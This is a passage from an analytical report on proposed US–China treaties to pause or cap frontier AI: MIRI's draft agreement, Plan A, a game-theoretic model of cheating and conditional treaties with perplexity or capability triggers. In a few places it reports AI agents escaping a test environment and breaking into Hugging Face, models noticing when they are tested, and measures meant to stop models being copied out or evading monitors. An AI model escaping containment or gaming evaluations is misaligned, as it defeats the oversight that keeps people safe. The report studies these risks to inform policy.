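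A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must also remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, which reduces the risk that it might leave and immediately start a large training run. But a government that has decided to race has little reason to give up that equipment first, and the authors admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. Both militaries would presumably object strongly, but the switches would make a breakout (an attempt to advance beyond the agreed limit) much harder.

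### The staged route

The authors don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. Appendix C describes six stages:

1. The two presidents make a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
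3. They negotiate the training limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds it safely.

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel and said that humans should stay involved in military decisions. These steps cover small parts of the first two stages, but the two countries had not promised to exchange reports or announce training runs.

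The stages have no dates, and the authors call them one hypothetical path. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks, and an AI treaty may be needed sooner. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), one of the draft's authors, argues that there is no clear point of no return to wait for. He wants governments to start by tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places and funding better monitoring technology. None of these steps stops anyone's training, so a government could take them even if it doubts that a pause will ever be necessary.

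### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that governments don't want this agreement. MIRI accepts this, and also that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. Abecassis compares the plan to alliances of former enemies against an urgent common threat. But those allies could see the threat, whereas many officials still doubt that superintelligence is one. MIRI's reply is a good reason to have a draft ready, but it is weaker as a forecast, because the crisis that changes minds might come from a model that already exists.

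Article VIII would also make some ordinary science illegal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that they see no other way to stop progress under a fixed cap. The table above supports the second claim. The line is hard to draw because the text bans methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and researchers often can't know beforehand whether a method will do so. Scher doesn't settle the boundary either. Safety research would also suffer, since a technique that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful, and experiments on weak models may reveal little about strong ones. Plan A, a rival design, would let more of this work continue under supervision. Lawmakers can't judge what they would be voting for until someone writes a usable list of banned topics.

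Governments could misuse the powers the agreement gives them, which include tracking researchers' jobs, interviewing them and perhaps monitoring their computers. The authors answer that the present course is worse, because whoever controls the first superintelligence might hold unrivalled power, and they think that could be as few as one to ten people. To limit misuse, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. Scher accepts that bad actors could use some of the methods for political repression.

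The comparison is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is close. A Chinese computer scientist who criticises the government has reason to fear a list of restricted researchers either way. Monitoring chips threatens individuals much less than monitoring people does, so a treaty should rely on chip monitoring as far as it can. In countries with courts or other bodies that are independent, one of them should have to approve any surveillance of named researchers.

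Companies and armies will worry about their secrets. Inspectors would see complete training code and data, but they could not remove any storage devices, and the system would log what they looked at. Sensitive sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. However, the technical body must pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments, so both would receive a French company's methods, for example. The earlier version kept declared training runs confidential unless they broke the rules. If the agreement collapsed, each side would also know more about how to catch up with the other. Sharing only a verdict on each run would protect companies better, but the United States and China might not trust that verdict, which is presumably why the rule changed.

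The military exception is harder to fix, because each side will fear secret military projects most. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under START despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging, but AI inspectors would have to find out what a computer is doing, which is harder than counting missiles as the START inspectors did.

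Critics also say that the draft doesn't make clear how its limits would end. Its duration is unlimited, and its drafters only suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as several years of success in solving safety problems. They think later leaders will know more and should decide. Leaving the details to those leaders is reasonable, but either council member could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree, and governments will want some idea of what would end the ban before they sign.

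### The 10^24 limit at the end of 2026

MIRI calls the limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms available when the agreement starts. It assumed the agreement would start one to two years after the proposal, a period that includes the end of 2026.

The gamble still looks reasonable for new models. The largest known training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training becomes 3× more efficient in a year, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would match a 2025 run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 60×, it would match a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth the size of the largest. A second year at 20× would bring a run at the limit almost level with the largest 2025 runs, and a second year at 60× would put it well ahead of them. If the higher estimates are right, the limit would be too loose by the end of 2027 unless research had slowed by then.

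The limit is also very low compared with what companies now spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spent the price of a training run at the limit, a million dollars, about every 13 minutes. Companies will ask for a higher limit. Thousands of other organisations can afford to train at this one, so inspectors would have far more developers to watch than under a limit of 10^26.

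Existing models are the bigger problem. The draft lets people keep running them because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. That assumption was weaker by late 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and companies had handed more of their research to AI. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few, and that nobody can prove every copy is gone. If today's best models can already speed up AI research substantially, governments would have to monitor how people use them as well as what companies train.

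The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training deserves more attention than the 10^24 FLOP limit on new models, because a company could spend 10^23 FLOP improving its strongest existing model, whereas a new model starts from nothing. Epoch AI also notes that there is too little public data to measure how quickly further training is becoming more efficient. If negotiators have to raise one of the limits, they should start with the one on new models.

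## Plan A and a model of how long a pause can hold

MIRI's draft would keep AI below a fixed limit for decades. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would instead let developers continue under joint US–Chinese rules, stop them for about five years once AI matches the best human experts, and then allow superintelligence. It published this proposal on 9 July 2026 as a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on the group's earlier, gloomier forecast, *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction".

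### From 2029 to 2040

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that it gives the American government unusually good judgement but has every other country pursue its own interests. In 2029 the United States proposes joint regulation of AI to China. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Plan A predicts that without the deal, companies would build superintelligence in 2030.

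Under Plan A, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training stronger models in the early 2030s, but only in monitored data centres and under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In 2035 the governments stop raising it. By then AI is as good as the top human experts in every field, and millions or billions of copies work on making superintelligence safe and on most other problems. Development restarts in 2040, but the pause can continue indefinitely if the safety problems remain unsolved, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

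Change would still feel fast under the ceiling. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would still have paid work, and the rest would live on a dividend from the AI economy. Governments would cap economic growth at one doubling a year by limiting and trading rights to computing power.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the agreement would look more like American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, than like a treaty that two presidents sign before going home. This arrangement would suit a ceiling that keeps changing. But a new president could drop an understanding between officials much more easily than a ratified treaty, and the plan has to outlast at least two American presidential terms.

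### Declared data centres and open research

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing ones, then move nearly all of them to sites that the other government can audit. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The methods are much the same as those in MIRI's draft. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

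Verification would be cheap if Plan A's estimates are right. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1–1%, or $20 million to $200 million for a $20 billion data centre. These figures cover equipment but not what a company loses when a rival learns its methods.

That loss could be large, because the plan requires total research transparency. Companies would publish how they design and train their models and everything else that goes on in their research data centres. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights". Conversations with customers would stay private. This openness would let outside scientists spot dangerous methods and let the public check which values a company had trained into its AI. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would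 be nice* supports this part of the plan for the first of these reasons. But as under MIRI's draft, a country that left the deal would keep what it had learned from its rival.

MIRI's draft puts a joint technical body in charge of training, whereas Plan A leaves each country to regulate its own companies and lets the others verify the results. Governments would find Plan A easier to accept, and neither Washington nor Beijing could block an inspection by refusing to vote for it. But Plan A's main limit is a level of capability, which is much easier to dispute than a FLOP count, and a lenient regulator could approve a model that other countries think exceeds the limit. The deal would probably need a compute threshold as well.

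### Computing power that a rival can switch off

If countries kept building data centres during a pause and the deal then collapsed, Kokotajlo says, developers might race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before the deal, so the race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. Plan A therefore tries to make the new computing power reversible. Each side would hold kill switches for data centres that the other built after the deal, or the two would build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. Plan A calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

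Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats the host countries merely as convenient places to put data centres. Friedman also argues that vulnerable data centres could tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because some weapons would survive a first strike. These data centres would not, so a government that expected an attack would want to use them while it could.

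The threat also gets harder to carry out as the plan succeeds. By 2036 most Americans would depend on income from AI, so switching off the new data centres would cut off their income as well as the research. A government might hesitate to do that to a rival that could do the same to it. Kill switches would work best if they covered only the data centres that train models. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody trained models in the data centres that serve customers.

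### Why the authors would not wait longer

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Arms-control agreements often collapse. The START treaties lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project could also reach superintelligence using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, though Plan A calculates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would make inspection less reliable each year, as they would under MIRI's draft. Alexander adds that delay leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, which safe AI might reduce.

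These are good reasons to use the time well but weaker reasons to set an end date, because an unstable pause could still be better than a restart if researchers haven't made superintelligence safe by 2040. The plan allows for this by letting the pause continue.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. Their reply to critics puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50%. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2.5–10% chance that such a deal both begins and holds until 2040.

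Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match those rules. He expects this to slow China too.

### Critics on both sides

Many critics think there is no need to slow down because superintelligence isn't coming soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Ramez Naam, one of the critics Mowshowitz answers, calls superintelligence "a made up threat" and sees controls on computing as authoritarian. If Naam is right about the threat, Plan A would do less harm than a ban such as MIRI's, because a ceiling on AI capability at the level of top experts has no effect until AI reaches that level. But companies would still have given up their trade secrets, and governments would have gained powers over computing that they might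 not give back.

Others doubt that the plan is politically feasible. Semafor wrote that it reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside greed and personal interest. Two commentators in Mowshowitz's survey, Yishan and Prakash, doubt that China would accept second place or that Washington would accept a tie. Plan A favors China on this point, since open research and a shared ceiling would let Chinese companies catch up. Plan A presents this as an advantage because it prevents a few companies from controlling the strongest AI, but an American president would have to defend that outcome to Congress.

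Mitchell Porter argues that the pause comes too late. Porter expects that with millions of expert-level AIs at work, humans would lose control within a few years, however much regulation there was. The authors replied by asking who would build superintelligence. They argued that official projects would be open to inspection, and that a secret one would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. They gave a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching even the level of top experts undetected before 2040. This is a reasonable answer about secret projects, but Porter is more worried about the permitted AIs.

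Plan A would guard against its AIs by keeping them in secure data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and by having AIs from other companies monitor them. Alexander accepts that this would not contain a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, which is a reason to doubt that these measures would contain a billion expert-level AIs for five years. Pausing at a lower level of capability would be safer, but the AIs would be less useful for safety research.

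Some critics would stop AI development altogether, which the scenario calls Plan S. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person wanted penalties for researchers who share new methods, almost the opposite of research transparency. An author replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but called a full shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A contributor from Lightcone, which helped with the project, preferred to restrict the supply of chips and thought that this alone would gain 15–30 years in many cases.

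Cheating might also be worthwhile for a country that doesn't expect its secret project to win. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that China could sign, run a secret project that failed, and still benefit because the deal had slowed the United States. But China would have slowed down too, and if the project were discovered, the race would restart with China behind. Whether cheating is attractive depends on how likely discovery is and how soon it would come.

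### How long a cheater needs to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when a country would do better by cheating on a pause like Plan A's. The model starts with a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The follower may then attempt a secret breakout.

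The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level while the leader stayed stopped. It is longer than six months because the follower has two sources of progress:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

The last term is what the follower learns from the leader, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes this way each month. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If speeds are otherwise constant, the catch-up time in months is

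ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is how much the follower learns from the leader at the start, divided by how much it discovers itself. With u = 3.9 and δ = 0.132, a six-month lead gives a catch-up time of 12 months. In the full version research accelerates as AI improves, and Gan chooses the follower's speed and δ so that the answer is again 12 months.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart after an alarm. The main example assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so the two are equal. The window then shrinks for the following reasons:

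1. The agreement freezes both countries' models, so the follower stays the same distance behind.
2. Both countries keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months in the example, so after two years there is 16 times as much.
3. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power. If the follower resumed after two years, its own research would run four times as fast as at the start.
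4. It would therefore cover the same distance in 5.74 months instead of 12.

Anyone comparing the two countries' models would see a constant six-month gap and could easily miss that the leader had lost half its time to respond.

### What deterrence costs

A follower that cheats may get caught before it catches up. How much monitoring it takes to deter cheating depends on how the country values each outcome. Gan gives both countries these values:

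| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other side never responds | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

Each country therefore gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Of this, 0.9 comes from reducing the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 10%, and 0.6 from spending less on development. A country that discovers a breakout will restart, because racing is worth more to it than waiting.

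Let m be the average rate per month at which inspectors would discover a breakout, and w the response window in months. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which means that inspectors need at least a 32% chance of discovering the breakout in time, or

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Each country loses 27 × m to monitoring, in the same units. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains, so m can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months long. In the example, the window shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

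| Month of the pause | Computing power | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12 months | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 2× | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 4× | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 8× | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 16× | 5.74 months | 0.067 | −0.30 |

After two years inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

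Deterrence in this sense is weaker than most governments would want. If the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most either country would accept.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
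| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
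| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes complying with the agreement safer. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, this research cuts the remaining risk by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the example raises the value of cooperation to 2.6, so a window of 5.44 months is then enough. A treaty could include a commitment to matched research at little extra cost if the same inspectors checked it.

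A follower with the leader's computing power and a six-month lag would catch up in 4.4 months, because it hardly needs to learn from the leader. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by the same equations it would last only about five months. These results are discouraging because China would probably demand equality as a condition of joining.

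The model's mechanism is much more reliable than any of its dates, because most of the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan chose the values of the outcomes, the cost of monitoring and the rate of computing growth as illustrations, and writes that no evidence guides the values that countries put on survival and control. The example also fixes the window for a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrank too, the last month the pause can hold could fall from 18.9 to 12.4.

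The example also assumes that overtaking the leader is enough to decide the outcome. In the simulation, a leader that failed to notice a breakout for three years would fall behind but still reach expert-level AI first once it restarted training. A breakout is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful, for example in a cyberattack.

A higher risk from racing doesn't always make an agreement easier. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained race at 75%, and the simulation gives 80% when two countries race. A leader facing that risk would rather let a cheater go ahead than race it, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months of pausing. Under the simulation's risk estimates, both countries would cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

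In the same simulation, if both countries comply with a three-year pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 2.3%, provided that the first country to reach expert-level AI ends the danger from the other country's AI. A two-year pause leaves a 7% risk if that condition is met and a 79% risk if the second country's AI remains dangerous.

### Five years of Plan A

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example. Gan's figure of 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring is a little too low here because it assumes a three-year pause, in which the planned restart would come before anyone who cheated after that month could catch up. With a five-year pause, the same equations show cooperation lasting until about month 37, or about month 42 if the benefit of matched safety research is included. By month 60 the window would be down to five weeks.

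The example also freezes AI once it can automate the engineering of AI systems, while Plan A stops at the much higher level of top experts. Plan A lets rivals catch up before the pause begins, so the United States and China would be close to equal in 2035. In the example with equal rivals, the pause breaks down after about a year. Publishing all research makes this worse, because anything that helps the follower learn from the leader shortens the time needed to catch up.

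But Plan A's inspections should make cheating much harder than it is in the example. There, the cheater restarts its entire national research programme. Under Plan A, inspectors would be watching nearly all the chips, and a secret project would have to use the 1.5% they had missed. If that project couldn't add chips, the same equations give it a catch-up time of roughly two and a half years, whenever it began. Monitoring may also be cheaper than in the example, where it uses up more than half of the gains from cooperation on the first day. That seems too much for equipment that adds at most 1% to the price of a data centre.

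Kill switches would help by leaving a country worse off if it is caught cheating. In the example, a country that gets caught can still fall back on the ordinary race, worth 1.0. If its rival could disable its newest data centres and leave it with 0.5, a window of 5.4 months would be enough, and cooperation would last until about month 26. The switches don't help against an undiscovered breakout, because the cheater can use its new chips until it is caught.

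### Limiting the number of chips

Restricting chips would slow or stop the shrinking of the window. If neither country's computing power grew during the pause, the window would stay at 12 months, and the agreement would not weaken for this reason. If computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, with the other starting figures unchanged, both countries would cooperate in a five-year pause until about month 35.

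Better algorithms would still shorten the window, because they let a cheater do more research with the same chips. Plan A's rules are meant to slow algorithmic progress and make most improvement come from more computing power. This makes sense in the early 2030s, because inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas. It becomes a weakness once the pause begins, because a cheater could use those same chips.

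Plan A calls for the number of chips to keep growing because the dividend and most of the promised cures and inventions depend on it. A complete freeze from 2035 would be hard to defend to voters who had been getting richer every year. One compromise would tie the growth of computing power to the response window. Inspectors would estimate each year how long a breakout would take, and the two countries could add chips only if that estimate stayed above an agreed minimum, such as nine months. Cheaper or faster monitoring would allow a lower minimum and therefore more chips, which would give AI companies a reason to pay for better inspections.

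## Treaties that start on a trigger and end on a condition

To sign MIRI's draft or Plan A, a government would first have to accept that AI will need a pause. Under a conditional treaty, governments would only have to agree now on how to monitor AI developers and what would trigger a pause, which would begin only if the trigger occurred. A government that expects to stop next year could sign the same treaty as one that thinks superintelligence is fifty years away and doesn't expect to stop anything.

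### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* traces one detailed version, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, to an article that the group, a nonprofit, wrote for Time magazine. Governments would pause AI when their AI safety institutes found that its risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten turned the idea into provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*:

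- The institutes set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it.
- They test every model above it during training, with access to the model's inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors check each developer's security and safety management.
- Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing power they use.
- If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states make sure its development pauses.

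The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need both the United States and China. Unlike several rival proposals, it has no exemption for a shared international laboratory.

The last provision is narrower than the idea in Time because it stops only the model that failed. If the institutes halted an OpenAI model, DeepSeek could go on training a similar one until its own model failed a test. To work as a pause treaty, the text would have to require that one finding stop every training run at that level, which would make each finding far more consequential.

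Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had earlier proposed a treaty without a trigger, presented in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023). As soon as it took effect, it would have banned models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and required safeguards above 10^21. It is now mainly of historical interest, partly because of its drafting. The ban covered "possession and use", so people would have had to give up GPT-4, whereas MIRI's draft lets them keep existing models. Any two ratifications would have brought the treaty into force, however small the countries. It also counted only 32-bit operations, which left a loophole because developers do most frontier training with shorter numbers.

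A treaty with a trigger is easier to sign than one with a cap like Miotti's, but it postpones the hardest argument to a time when companies have more to lose. Several companies that promised in Seoul to stop at dangerous thresholds later weakened those promises. Governments could do the same, although under a treaty doing so would breach international law.

### Who decides

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty doesn't say how the institutes would vote. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that the most sensitive tests need security clearance, so each institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The others would have to accept its results, so the United States and China would each depend on the other's institute to test the other's models. As of early 2025, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five organisations that together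 did similar work.

The voting rule would make a large difference. Suppose a model is dangerous, and the American and Chinese institutes each have a 60% chance of noticing. If both must agree before a pause begins, it begins only 36% of the time. If either can start one, it begins 84% of the time, but false alarms also become more common. If each institute would wrongly condemn a safe model 10% of the time, the chance of an unnecessary pause rises from 1% to 19%. (Real institutes would share methods and make some of the same mistakes, so the two rules would differ less than this.)

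Neither government would let the other's officials stop its companies indefinitely. They might accept a rule that lets either institute start a 30-day pause but requires both to agree to extend it. A month would give the unconvinced side time to repeat the tests.

According to The Decoder, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, and OpenAI has asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

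### Compute, capability tests and expert judgement

Training compute would make a poor trigger, because nobody knows how much compute separates safe models from dangerous ones. The proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews set the starting point for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

Capability tests measure danger more directly. Evaluators check, for example, whether a model can break into computer systems, deceive people or copy itself. But small changes to the wording of a question can change the score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's institute has said its tests can't certify a model as safe.

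Luca Righetti, whose argument the paper cites, points out that a model that can't answer hard questions about biology probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that can answer them may still be harmless. He therefore wants tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be good evidence for a trigger, but the developer could have a stronger model by the time the results arrive.

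Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on the developer instead, as other dangerous industries already do. The US nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for a frontier model. A treaty that began with a strict version of the rule would therefore amount to a ban and would no longer be conditional.

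That leaves expert judgement, which can take everything into account but is hard to turn into a legal rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Few people are better placed to judge this, but a government that wanted to keep scaling could agree with the whole statement, because Pachocki didn't specify when to stop.

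### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that is more precise. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

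Lower values are better. This quantity is also called the pretraining loss because developers calculate it after the text-prediction stage and before any later training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

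| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI links it to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The limit is the trigger in this proposal, and the milestone is the condition for continuing.

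A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal is also meant for companies, though governments could put the same measure in a treaty.

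Better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same compute threshold, but not under the same perplexity limit. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers can also measure perplexity during a run and stop when they reach the limit.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers and successful work. Developers can change a model's loss by changing how they train it or how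 they format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the figures that Anthropic used for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

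A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among openly available reasoning models, ability at a given perplexity rises 52% as fast as ability at the frontier of such models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, and companies under a limit would presumably put more effort into whatever it still allowed.

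Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 780. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.78. If the other splits it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.60, and it appears to have already passed OpenAI's danger zone. Negotiators could fix this by dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens and having inspectors choose the test passages. The inspectors would need to keep the passages secret, since a developer could train on them.

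Combining a perplexity limit with a cap on total computation, including reinforcement learning, would be stronger than using either alone. The cap would restrain the later training that perplexity doesn't measure, and the perplexity limit would keep better prediction algorithms from undermining the cap. Neither would prevent gains from better reinforcement learning methods.

According to oaoage, Kaplan would track measures including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also says outside evaluators will check such figures. These measures are better signs of danger than perplexity, but like Wagman's warning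 signs, they would require each government to let the other's inspectors inside its companies.

### When the trigger comes too late

*International Agreements on AI Safety* concedes that people may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm, and recommends mandatory incident reports to build support earlier. OpenAI fits this pattern: Axios reports that it paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. That incident was survivable, but a treaty triggered by an incident depends on a survivable one happening before an unsurvivable one.

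Tests could also become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki expects models to notice more often when someone is testing them, and current methods of checking them to work less well, just as perplexity falls into the range where new abilities should appear. Governments would most need a trigger at that point, but one based on tests would be at its least dependable.

Even a perfect warning takes time to act on. Let D be the amount of training, adjusted for better algorithms, at which a model becomes dangerous. If that amount grows by a factor of g each year, and governments need t years between the warning and the last data centre stopping, the trigger can't safely be higher than

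D ÷ g^t

With tenfold growth a year, the trigger has to be below a third of D if the delay is six months, and below a tenth of D if it is a year. Nobody knows D, so cautious governments would need to set the trigger lower still. It might then fire soon after the treaty took effect, which would remove some of the treaty's appeal to sceptical governments.

Shortening the delay is more promising. Miotti's treaty would have required each member to prepare an emergency plan for halting a training run and to test it regularly. The United States and China could run these tests without agreeing on a limit, and each would learn how long the other takes to stop.

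### Conditions for lifting a pause

Governments are more likely to start a pause if they know how it can end, but older treaties offer little help with this. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none names conditions that would end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

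Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition tracks the real risk, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it.
- **Sovereignty:** each state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the world has met the condition.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

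That is also Finke's order of importance, on the assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The paper grades seven options:

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
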